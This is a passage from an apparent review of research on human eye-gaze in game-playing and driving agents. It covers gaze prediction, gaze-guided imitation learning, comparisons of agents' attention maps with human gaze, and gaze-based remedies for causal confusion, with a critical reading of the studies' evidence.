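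These figures somewhat overstate how well the network predicts gaze. Players never look at large parts of the screen, so a map that is always bright in the usual places can also have a high AUC. The correlation with the target (CC) was more modest, between 0.441 and 0.706. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the network with a fixed map of each game's usual gaze positions. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. In Enduro, a fixed spot at the centre of the screen captured about five times as much of the gaze predicted by that paper's model as chance would, but in Freeway only 1.7 times as much. Enduro's high score may therefore be due in good part to players usually looking at the same places, while Freeway's AUC of 0.972 is harder to explain that way.

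Low-level saliency failed to predict gaze. Its AUC was below the chance level of 0.5 in five of the eight games, including Seaquest (0.352), and adding it to the network brought no overall improvement. The parts of the screen that stand out are evidently a poor guide to where a player needs to look. Optical flow by itself did better than low-level saliency on AUC and CC in every game, but far worse on KL (8.3 to 13.1, compared with 3.8 to 4.7). This is another case of vague maps scoring better on KL. Adding optical flow to the frames helped most in Venture, where the speed of the monsters matters.

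The network needs little data. After training on a single 15-minute session, its AUC was above 0.88 in Ms. Pac-Man and above 0.94 in the other seven games. But gaze differs between people. When the researchers trained a network on one player and tested it on the same player, the average CC was 0.478. When they tested it on the other players, the average fell to 0.387, and for one pair of players in Breakout the CC dropped by 0.419. A network trained on everyone's gaze therefore predicts a blend of a few people's habits, and an agent or another player that attends elsewhere is not necessarily making a mistake.

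### A policy with a masked copy of the screen

The plain imitation learner in this study is a convolutional network that takes the current frame and predicts which of 18 actions the player took. AGIL adds a second channel, which processes a masked copy of the frame while the first processes the original. To make the copy, AGIL multiplies each pixel by the predicted gaze map's value at that point, so places where a person would probably look stay visible and the rest goes dark. The network averages the two channels' outputs and uses the result to choose an action.

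The researchers also tested foveated images, which imitate the retina by keeping the picture sharp around the recorded gaze point and blurring it more with distance. This version also received the original frame. They preferred the predicted map because recorded gaze is noisy and marks only one place at a time, although a player may be attending to several objects. Human gaze also can't be recorded when the agent plays by itself.

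| Game | Actions predicted: plain | Actions predicted: foveated | Actions predicted: AGIL | Game score: plain | Game score: AGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81.5% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Enduro | 60.6% | 60.5% | 61.9% | 239.8 | 295.7 |
| River Raid | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 2,420 | 3,339 |
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 51.4% | 61.6% | 252 | 789 |
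| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 65.1% | 70.6% | 1,070 | 1,755 |
| Centipede | 61.9% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 5,543 | 9,515 |
| Venture | 46.7% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 363 | 468 |

AGIL predicted actions much better than the plain learner in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to deal with several objects at once, but no better in Freeway and River Raid. It scored higher than the plain learner in all eight games, by 3.4% to 1,144%. Its scores were still far below the best human scores, such as 508 in Breakout and 201,130 in Seaquest, except in Freeway, where the best human score was 33.

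Zhang and colleagues explain part of the gain with an example from Seaquest. Two identical enemies are near the submarine, one to the left and one above, and the player's gaze shows which one the player is about to deal with. Recorded gaze can supply this information, but the gaze network predicts gaze from the screen alone, so its prediction can only indicate which enemy players usually look at in such a position. Any benefit from the predicted map must therefore come from making information in the frames easier for the policy to use.

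Some of that information may have nothing to do with human attention. The plain learner receives one frame, while the gaze network receives four. The mask can therefore give the policy the direction of the ball in Breakout, which a single frame does not show. Breakout had by far the largest relative gain in score. The extra frames could also partly explain why the predicted map helped more than recorded gaze. A fairer test would give the plain learner four frames as well. When Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) retested AGIL on their own recordings in *GABRIL* and tuned the number of frames, its average gain in score was only 3.5%.

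### The larger Atari-HEAD dataset

Atari-HEAD, short for Atari Human Eye-Tracking and Demonstration, covers 20 games and 117 hours of play by four amateurs. It contains 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples, with an average gaze error of 0.40 degrees. Most of the play is in 15-minute trials that start from the beginning of the game. For each game, one player also continued until the game ended or two hours had passed. In eight games, the scores from these long sessions matched or exceeded the world records the researchers list, although they warn against submitting them as records because the game paused until the player acted.

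A gaze network trained on the frames alone had an average AUC of 0.971 over the 20 games. AGIL predicted more of the players' actions than plain imitation in every game, by 7 percentage points on average. It also scored higher in 19 of the 20 games. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement in score of 115%, but Breakout accounts for nearly half of that because its score rose from 1.3 to 16.1. The median improvement is about 52%.

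Better action prediction did not reliably bring higher scores. In Breakout, AGIL predicted 81.6% of actions correctly and the plain learner 80.7%, while always guessing the most common action would have been right 80.0% of the time. In Space Invaders, AGIL's accuracy was 8.5 points higher, but it scored 248.2 to the plain learner's 247.1. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) points out that several actions are often equally good. In Breakout, for example, the paddle's movements do not affect the score while the ball is moving upwards, but predicting them counts as much towards accuracy as predicting the movement that saves the ball.

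### How good the recorded play is

Researchers disagree about the quality of Atari-HEAD. Guo and colleagues, who used its gaze data to compare trained agents with people, call the play "world expert-level" and about 35 times better than the human performance in earlier research. Three of them had also helped produce the dataset. The figure seems to come from the two-hour sessions. Over the 18 games that allow the comparison, scores from those sessions average 35 times the human scores that DeepMind published in 2015, while scores from the 15-minute trials average only about five times DeepMind's. DeepMind's players also had to play at full speed, whereas the Atari-HEAD players had extra time to think. The Atari-HEAD players were amateurs, though "expert-level" may be a fair description of their decisions.

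Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained plain imitation learners on Atari-HEAD, and the learners scored low. They suggest in a footnote that the dataset's human players may have played suboptimally, but give no figures. They instead collected their own dataset of 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games, at 10 to 20 frames a second, and discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or played badly.

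The published scores do not show that the new recordings are better to learn from. Of the 11 games the two datasets share, plain imitation scored higher with the new recordings in five, including Seaquest (506 against 206), and lower in six, including Road Runner (13,118 against 28,311). The comparison is rough because the groups trained their networks differently. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used a harder version of the games, in which the console repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

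A low imitation score is weak evidence that the human players were poor. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, trained plain imitation learners on Atari-HEAD and on an older dataset recorded by online volunteers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the learners reached less than 5% of the human score with both datasets, even though the Atari-HEAD players had scored higher than the volunteers. One likely reason is that a learner's small errors lead it into positions that good players avoid, where it has few examples to follow, and better play can leave it with even fewer.

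The choice of learner also makes a large difference. Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, used the recordings of a single Atari-HEAD player. In Asterix, plain imitation scored 306 on average. A learner that weighted hand-written rules about objects on the screen scored 2,519, and 6,308 when it also used predicted gaze. The rules supplied some of that skill, but the recordings allow much better play than plain imitation gets from them. The human scores are also high, and they are more direct evidence of the players' skill.

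### What the mask shows about the policy

AGIL's gaze map is a model of where the human players would look. The agent uses it at every step, but it is not the agent's attention map. The researchers train the gaze network first, on gaze alone, and the policy afterwards, so replacing the policy with an untrained one would not change the map for the same frames. The map does not show even what the network passed on from each location, as an attention layer's weights do.

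The channel with the original frame gives the policy access to everything on the screen. If training leaves the outputs of the masked channel close to zero, the policy relies almost entirely on the original frame. It might then use the score display or an enemy in a corner where the gaze map is dark, while the map stays bright on the object a person would watch. Removing the original frame would not fully solve the problem, because the gaze network computes the mask from the whole screen. A change in a dark area can still move the bright area and so affect the action.

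Zhang and colleagues had good reason to keep the original frame, since players also act on things they remember. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, measured how much the area outside a player's gaze matters for predicting the player's actions. For each of the 20 Atari-HEAD games, they trained six networks, including one set up much like AGIL but with recorded gaze. For some networks, they replaced everything more than about 6 degrees from the gaze point with an average picture of the game, leaving only about 9% of the screen visible. They scored each network by how much its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common action. Hiding the outer area reduced this margin by 35% to 44% in the median game, while withholding the gaze maps reduced it by only 2% to 3%.

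The players' actions therefore depended on much more than what they were looking at, or at least on things that can be inferred from the rest of the screen. The experiment cannot separate peripheral vision from memory, because an object the player looked at a second ago is usually still on the screen. The researchers also did not run the opposite test of hiding only the area around the gaze point. Still, a policy that imitates these players well almost certainly uses parts of the screen that the gaze map does not highlight.

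In a 2025 study, Krauss and Yairi used a stricter mask, training reinforcement learning agents that received only 16% of the grid of image features. The agents played poorly in all six games when the cells came from a model of human players' gaze over the last three seconds. When the cells came from a map trained to predict the players' actions, the agents did about as well on average as agents that received the full image. In Enduro, this map included the player's own car, which people rarely look at but have to steer.

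Thammineni and colleagues built a policy with a learned gate that either lets through a map of predicted gaze or blocks it. An open gate shows that the map was available to the policy, but not that the policy used it. In the six games they tested, the gate was open for less than 40% of frames, and in Seaquest for only about 7%. In Breakout, it opened as the ball came down towards the paddle and closed after the ball bounced away. The timing seems to matter, because the policy scored 608 in Asterix with the learned gate and 408 with one that opened at random. Gaze data can influence the policy even when the gate is closed, because the policy also receives features from layers trained to predict gaze.

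Researchers could test whether AGIL's policy uses the mask by changing the mask and leaving the original frame alone. In the Seaquest example, they could move the bright area from the enemy on the left to the one above and see whether the submarine changes course. They could also remove an enemy from the original frame and keep the masked copy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report neither test. Their results show that the extra channel helped the agent, but not which objects the agent used in any particular decision.

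## Comparing trained agents' attention with human gaze

AGIL's gaze map comes from people, and the policy that receives it may rely on other parts of the screen. A saliency map comes from the agent, but it doesn't show which of its bright areas would matter to a good player. Guo and colleagues made both kinds of map for the same frames of Atari games, using agents that had learned to play by reinforcement learning alone, without gaze data. They measured how closely the agents' attention matched people's and asked whether the differences could explain the agents' mistakes.

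### A stand-in for the human player

They trained agents with the PPO algorithm on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. They report 540 agents, which differ only in random seed and in how much weight they give to distant rewards. Five seeds, seven weightings and six games make only 210 agents, so the total probably includes copies saved at different points in training.

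The researchers made the agents' maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and scaled each map to sum to one. Five agents that differed only in their random seed produced nearly the same map for a given frame, with an average CC of 0.924 between pairs, so the researchers averaged the five maps.

For each game, Guo and colleagues recorded a trained agent playing until the game ended and sampled 100 test frames from the recording. No human gaze had been recorded for these frames. Recordings of people playing well are a poor substitute, because agents get into trouble that good players avoid. The researchers therefore trained a gaze network on Atari-HEAD and used its predictions as the human map. On human play left out of the training data, the predictions had an average CC of 0.562 with recorded gaze, ranging from 0.447 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.666 in Ms. Pac-Man.

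These figures do not measure how accurate the predictions are on the agents' frames. The network has few examples of where people look in positions that good players rarely reach, and there are no recordings to check its predictions against. Low similarity can therefore mean either that the agent attends to the wrong place or that the network predicted human gaze incorrectly.

### Similarity and score

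The agents' maps already had a CC of 0.170 with predicted human gaze before training, and this rose to 0.320 after training. In Freeway, the map gradually narrowed to the chicken the agent steers across the road. In Ms. Pac-Man, the similarity fell at first and rose later.

The researchers also recorded the game score at ten points in training and correlated it with how similar the agents' attention was to human gaze. As controls, they correlated the score with the attention's similarity to a map of motion and to a map of low-level saliency. They also compared finished agents trained with different algorithms. The table gives the correlations with score, with similarity measured by CC.

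| Game | Human gaze, during training | Motion, during training | Low-level saliency, during training | Human gaze, across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.63 |

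Montezuma's Revenge is missing because the PPO agents never scored a point in it. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity to human attention reliably predict changes in performance.

The correlations during training only weakly support this. Score and similarity both rise as training goes on, and any two quantities that rise over the same ten points will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. In Breakout, similarity to the motion map, the control, tracks the score almost as well as similarity to human gaze does, so the same reasoning would imply that attending to moving things also improves play. Skill could also cause the similarity. An agent that has learned to return the ball has a map that is bright on the ball because its actions now depend on it, and people look at the ball for the same reason.

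Comparing agents at the same stage of training would remove the shared trend. If human-like attention makes agents more skilled, equally trained agents with more human-like maps should tend to score higher. Guo and colleagues averaged the maps over the five seeds, so their figures cannot be used to test this.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with frames from human play and recorded fixations in place of predicted gaze. Recall, the share of fixated places where the agent's map is above its own average, still correlated with the score in Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, as did KL. In Frostbite, the score's correlation was −0.46 with recall and 0.34 with KL, and neither was significant. They write that using human data does not affect their main conclusions, which is true of the overall pattern but not of Frostbite.

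The comparison across algorithms is better evidence because each agent in it has finished training. It covers 24 agents per game, trained with reinforcement learning algorithms such as DQN and A2C or with artificial evolution. The average correlation is substantial, at 0.631. But the three to five agents from each algorithm probably resemble one another, so the comparison has far fewer than 24 independent cases. The algorithms also differ in many ways besides attention. In Frostbite, the correlation was again not significant.

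### How human-like is a CC of 0.32?

A correlation of 0.32 means that predicted gaze accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the agents' attention maps, because that share is the square of the correlation. Before training, the CC was already more than half its final value.

Guo and colleagues do not compare their agents with a fixed map that marks the same place in every frame. Krauss and Yairi (2025) made such a comparison, though the maps they tested were of a different kind. They trained networks to find the parts of the screen that best predict a player's next action, then measured how much predicted gaze fell on those parts, where 1 is the level expected by chance. Over six games, the average score was 3.75 for maps from human play, 3.25 for maps from agents' play and 2.92 for a fixed spot at the centre of the screen. In Space Invaders, the maps from agents' play matched human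 gaze better than the maps from human play. Agreement with gaze is therefore only a weak way to tell people from agents.

The masked agents in the same study test more directly whether human-like attention causes skill. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0 and an agent with the full picture is 1. Agents that received only the features where people were predicted to look scored 0.52, while those that received an equally small selection based on human actions scored 1.10. Looking only where people look was clearly not enough, but the test is harsh because it hides everything else. An agent that merely favoured those places could still use the rest of the screen.

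### Distant rewards and things people remember

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. The agent learns to increase

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₙ is the reward n steps ahead. At the usual setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. At 0.9999 it counts for 99%, and at 0.9 for less than 0.003%.

Averaged over the games, similarity to human gaze and relative score were highest when the discount factor γ was 0.9, but the best value for similarity varied by game. Similarity peaked at 0.9 in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, at both 0.9 and 0.99 in Freeway, and at 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge. In Frostbite, it peaked at 0.7 by CC and 0.5 by KL. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the score by 18% in Ms. Pac-Man and 15% in Seaquest, but in Seaquest attention was most human-like at 0.5.

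Because the researchers set γ themselves, the experiment shows that γ affects both attention and score. But γ also changes which actions the agent learns to prefer, so the change in attention may not have caused the change in score.

They think the peak occurs because a high γ draws an agent's attention to things that matter only in the long run. In Seaquest, the maps of agents with a γ of 0.99 or more were bright on the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, while the map of the agent with a γ of 0.9 was bright on an approaching enemy, like the human map. People rarely look at things like the oxygen bar because they can remember them between glances.

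If that is right, similarity falls partly because gaze doesn't show everything players use. A player who never keeps track of the oxygen will suffocate, so good players use it too, yet an agent that relies on the oxygen bar gets a lower CC. Guo and colleagues added KL to avoid this penalty, but it only partly succeeds because an agent's map has to add up to one, so weight on the bar leaves less for the enemy. If the human map puts 0.9 on the enemy and the agent's weight there falls by half, KL rises by 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62.

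Krauss and Yairi give an example from Space Invaders in their 2026 study of peripheral vision. The player is looking at the aliens while the cannon is under a shield, and moves right to get a clear shot. Networks that received the whole screen predicted this move, while those that received only the area around the gaze point predicted that the player would fire. A gaze map of this frame marks the aliens, but the player moved because of the shield. The researchers tentatively sorted all the recorded frames by which networks predicted the action well. In one group, containing 23% of the frames, the networks gave the player's action a probability of about 85% with the whole screen and less than 40% without the outer area.

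Similar maps can also come from different ways of looking. Lorenz and colleagues trained an agent that has to move its own gaze. It sees one patch of a 25-patch screen at a time and remembers the last four. They judge that its overall map of fixations was close to people's early in the game, but the order of its fixations was not. In one scene from Asterix, its character was in the top left corner while its gaze stayed on an empty part of the screen. In Seaquest, it scored 68 points, while human non-experts scored 156.

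### Bad perception or bad policy

An agent can lose a life because it misses a danger or because it responds badly to one it has detected. Guo and colleagues used human gaze to distinguish these causes. For each game except Freeway, which their agents played almost perfectly, they collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. If the agent's attention map was less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play, they diagnosed bad perception, meaning the agent was not attending to the objects that mattered. If the map was more like human gaze, they diagnosed bad policy, meaning the agent attended to the right objects but chose the wrong action.

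In Montezuma's Revenge, similarity fell significantly by both measures. In one frame, the agent's map highlighted the bottom of a ladder when it should have highlighted the character and the enemy about to reach it. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man. In one example, both maps highlighted Pac-Man and a ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. Similarity also rose in Seaquest, where both maps highlighted an empty oxygen bar but the agent did not refill it. Both kinds of failure occurred in Breakout. The agent's map missed the ball in one frame, and in another it highlighted the ball but the agent failed to make a save that was still possible.

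Distinguishing errors of perception from bad policy is useful, but similarity to human gaze is an unreliable way to do it. A bright ghost on a saliency map shows that blurring the ghost changes the agent's output, but not that the network has detected which way the ghost is moving or whether it is edible. An agent that mistook a dangerous ghost for an edible one would attend to it and steer into it. The method would classify this as bad policy, although the error was in perception.

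The last frame before a collision may also come too late to show the decisive mistake. An agent might attend to a ghost only after the ghost has blocked its only way out. The character and the enemy are close together in that frame, so the two maps may agree more because everything important is in one place. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never learned to score, so their ordinary play is not a sound baseline, and the gaze network was least accurate in that game.

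Researchers could test a diagnosis by changing the game state. In Ms. Pac-Man, they could switch the ghost between dangerous and edible, or move it to the other side of the character, and see whether the agent's action changes. If the action stays the same, the agent is not using that information, however bright the ghost is on the attention map. Guo and colleagues did not run this test.

### Frames the agents never reached

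A further experiment used 100 frames per game from human play at scores beyond the agents' best, such as 3,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man. In Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity between the agents' attention and human gaze dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this to new objects. For example, a polar bear appears late in Frostbite, and people looked near it. In a frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the human map highlighted an unfamiliar hazard on the left, while the agent's map highlighted things the agent had encountered before.

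Similarity went up in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late stages bring faster and more numerous objects but no new kinds. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because the late frames are more dangerous and resemble those just before a lost life. In Breakout, CC fell but KL hardly changed, perhaps because the agents still attended to the ball and paddle while the layout of the bricks was unfamiliar. They say both results need more controlled experiments.

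The change of frames also affects the human map. The gaze network was trained on the kind of play shown in the late frames, so its predictions should be more accurate there than on the agents' frames. This could account for some of the rise in similarity in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. It makes the drop in the other two games more convincing, because similarity fell even though the human map had probably improved.

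Guo and colleagues are fairly careful about what their comparisons can support. They repeat Atrey and colleagues' warning that saliency maps are for exploring rather than explaining, and recommend using their own method to find frames worth testing in experiments. They note that gaze doesn't capture covert attention, which would have to be measured from brain activity, and that people may play for rewards other than points. They also studied the effects of training and of the discount factor only in PPO agents. Even so, they suggest using human attention to guide an agent's learning, by rewarding the agent for attending where people look without penalising it for attending elsewhere.

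### Whether better agents keep becoming more human-like

Research on image recognition gives reason to doubt that the trend continues in stronger agents. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps on which people had marked the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between two halves of the human group, the most human-like network reached 38%. The most accurate network, which classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, reached 22%. Half of the networks scored no higher than a control that used the average human map for every photograph.

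Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe the pattern as a reversal. As networks became more accurate, they relied on more human-like features up to a point, and then on less human-like ones, such as background textures. Guo and colleagues' agents may all be too weak to have reached such a reversal. Their best scores in Seaquest were around 1,800, while Lorenz and colleagues list 356,584 for Dreamer, a later agent.

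Fel and colleagues also found that training networks to match the human maps made them more accurate and more human-like. Human-like attention may therefore help a network recognise objects, even if good networks do not develop it by themselves.

### Following attention from object to object

Beylier and colleagues track how much of an agent's saliency falls on each object during training, without comparing it to human data. They studied Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with the same four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN). They also recoloured the bricks in Breakout and gave agents a choice of two balls in Pong.

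Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to how much they contributed to its activity. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. In the Atari networks, this rule counts only positive contributions, so the maps leave out evidence against an action.

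The researchers apply the method twice. They first trace the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that together account for 90% of the relevance. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels and add up the relevance on each object. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a tenth of the second's. The ball's share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

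Using the same frames throughout training matters because the method is sensitive to the size of objects. In the researchers' own version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball raised its share even before the agent had learned anything. With fixed frames, any change in an object's share must come from a change in the network.

Most of the changes happened early. In Breakout, attention shifted towards the ball and paddle before the score noticeably improved. In the custom Pong, agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and last to their own, and this last step coincided with better play. As with the correlations of Guo and colleagues, it is unclear whether attention affected skill, because both may follow from training.

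Agents trained with different algorithms had different attention patterns in every game. Their separation ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale where 0 means that agents trained with different algorithms are as alike as those trained with the same one, and 1 means complete separation. As the bricks in Breakout had already shown, agents with similar skill can have very different attention patterns, which limits what anyone can infer about skill from attention, or about attention from skill.

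Beylier and colleagues also looked for the cause of the heavy reliance on bricks. DQN and QR-DQN store past moments of play in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO do not. The researchers retrained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers holding between 100 and 1,000,000 moments. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of attention rose from about 25% to about 60%. Among DQN agents with similar performance, those with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, the researchers changed the buffer size and saw both attention and behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation over time.

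A third set of experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received camera images and signals about the arm's position and movement, and it relied more on the arm signals than on the images. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres. These agents attended significantly more to the buttons, but they averaged −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons.

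This result fits the suspicion but does not confirm it, because the two groups had different training. A direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones, but the researchers do not report doing this. When they repeated the comparison with a gradient-based saliency method, the difference went in the same direction but was inconclusive.

The percentages depend on the saliency method. In the custom Pong, the three other methods tested put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation put more of it on the objects. Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as an object, which Beylier and colleagues acknowledge can hide relations such as distance and speed.

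## Using gaze to keep imitation learners off misleading cues

An imitation learner relies on whatever predicts the demonstrator's action, including things the demonstrator ignored. Several groups have tried to prevent this by recording where people look and training the network to respond most strongly to those places. They also add a misleading cue to the picture and measure how much worse the agent plays.

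### The brake light and the printed action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the data but is not the reason for it. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can imitate the recordings well by braking when the light is on. On the road it drives badly, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes. The second network has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well. A typical symptom of causal confusion is that the agent performs worse when it is given more information.

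De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Pong, Enduro and UpNDown by printing the demonstrator's previous action on every frame as a small number. If a demonstrator repeats the previous action in 95% of frames, a network that copies the number predicts 95% of the recorded actions correctly. But when the network plays by itself, the number shows the network's own last action, so it repeats its first move forever. In Pong, the networks that received the number predicted unseen recordings better than those that did not but scored fewer points, so checking predictions against recordings does not expose the fault.

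Misleading cues also occur naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of simulated driving in which adding the car's past positions to a network's input improved its predictions of human driving but almost doubled its collisions (from 3.4 to 6.5). *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a plain imitation learner in ordinary Pong relied on the score display. A learner trained with the display blanked out could also play when it was visible.

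De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as a remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of the factors in the picture, let it play using different subsets, and look for the subset that earns the most reward. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But the learner has to act before anyone knows whether it is safe, and the method depends on splitting the image into separate factors. Gaze offers a clue about which factors matter without trial runs, since a player has little reason to look at the printed number.

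### A penalty for neglecting what people look at

Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, developed a training loss that penalises a network only for neglecting what people look at, as Guo and colleagues also suggested. The network combines the features in each cell of its last convolutional layer into one number, then converts these numbers into a map P that adds up to one, as soft attention does. With Q as the gaze map, the coverage-based gaze loss is the KL divergence

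coverage loss = Σ Q ln(Q / P)

with a tiny constant added to Q and P to keep it finite. Training minimises a weighted mix of this loss and the usual imitation loss. The gaze maps come from a gaze prediction network, which the agent no longer needs once training is over.

Like Guo and colleagues, Saran and colleagues chose KL so that the network could use things that people remember without looking at them. Here too, the network is only partly free to do so, because the loss falls to zero only if the network puts no weight outside the places where people looked.

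With 15 minutes of Atari-HEAD play per game, the coverage loss raised a plain imitation learner's score in 19 of 20 games, by 95.1% on average. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. The median gain was about 47%. AGIL, which gives the policy a second copy of the frame, masked by predicted gaze, raised scores by 10.1% on average. With 300 minutes of play, the average gains were 86.2% for the coverage loss and 52.3% for AGIL. When Saran and colleagues gave AGIL's second channel the unmasked frame, scores still rose by 28.4%, so about half of AGIL's benefit may come from its larger network.

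They also printed the previous action on the frames. Learners with the coverage loss then outscored plain learners by 571% on average, but this figure depends almost entirely on Hero, where they scored 10,038 and plain learners scored 110. The median improvement was 49%. It is more informative to compare each learner's scores with and without the printed action, which lowered the plain learner's score by 47.8% on average and the score of the learner with the coverage loss by 34.0%. The loss therefore made learners less vulnerable to the cue, but their scores could still drop sharply, as in Alien, where the score fell from 2,045 to 439.

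One control experiment casts doubt on whether the benefit comes from human gaze. Using a type of learner that has to infer the player's actions from the frames, Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map with a map of what had just moved on the screen. With 300 minutes of play, the average gain was 343.6% with gaze and 212.9% with motion. The difference comes from Centipede, where the gains were 4,460% and 1,894%. Over the other 16 games for which both percentages exist, the average gain was about 108% with either map.

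### Dropping features away from the gaze

*Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses gaze to modify dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Ordinary dropout removes every feature with the same probability, but gaze-modulated dropout lowers the probability from 0.7 where the gaze map is zero to zero where the map is brightest. After training, the network multiplies each feature by its probability of being kept, so it still needs a predicted gaze map while driving.

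In a highway simulator, this lowered the error in predicted steering by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout on tracks that were not in the training data, but made little difference on familiar tracks. It also did better than dropout always centred on the middle of the picture, which suggests that the changing gaze position mattered. When the network drove by itself with other cars on the road, the average distance between infractions rose from 0.40 to 0.61 kilometres.

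### Training the network's activity to match a gaze mask

GABRIL, the 2025 method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses gaze only in training. Its target for each frame is a mask built from the gaze points of several frames:

gᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| × N(xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ; γ/β^|j|)

Here j runs from −k to k, and N is a bell-shaped blob centred on the gaze point of frame i + j, with a standard deviation of γ/β^|j|. The researchers then rescale the mask to run from 0 to 1. Past frames represent the player's short-term memory, and future frames are useful because the eyes often move to an object just before it becomes important. For Atari, α is 0.7 and β is 0.99, so a gaze point three frames away has about a third of the weight of the current one and a blob only 3% wider. Places where the gaze rests for several frames show up more strongly in the mask than places it crosses in a rapid jump.

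The network's own map comes from its last convolutional layer. GABRIL takes the absolute value of every feature, averages them within each cell, converts the averages into weights that add up to one, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This is an activation map. It shows where the layer's features are large, and unlike an attention layer's weights it does not control what the layer passes on. Training minimises

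L = L(imitation) + λ × mean of (P − g)²

where P is the activation map and the mean runs over all pixels and frames.

Squared error also penalises activity where the player did not look. If a player looks only at the first of three regions in a picture, the mask is (1, 0, 0). One network has the map (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a bright spot on one distraction, and another has (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The coverage loss is 0.51 for both, but the sum of squared errors is 0.32 for the first and 0.24 for the second. GABRIL's loss therefore penalises activity concentrated on a single distraction, such as a printed number, more than the same amount of activity spread over several regions.

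### A proof and its two conditions

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the design with a proof. They call a policy robust if its actions stay the same whenever the misleading factors in a scene change and the relevant ones stay fixed. They split the policy into an encoder ψ, which turns the image o into features, and a second part f, which turns the features into an action. Another function, φ, computes a map from the features.

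The first condition is that the demonstrator's gaze g does not depend on the misleading factors. The second is that the map reproduces the gaze exactly, so that g = φ(ψ(o)), and that φ is invertible, meaning that the features can be worked out from the map. The policy's action is then

f(ψ(o)) = f(φ⁻¹(g))

It depends on the image only through the gaze. Since the misleading factors do not affect the gaze, they cannot affect the action either.

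The researchers concede that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a driver may glance at the dashboard. The second condition fails because φ averages many features into one number, and features of 3 and 1 have the same average as features of 2 and 2. A policy with an invertible φ would also play poorly, because its features could contain only where a person would look, not what is there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues observe that a policy that always takes the same action is also perfectly robust.

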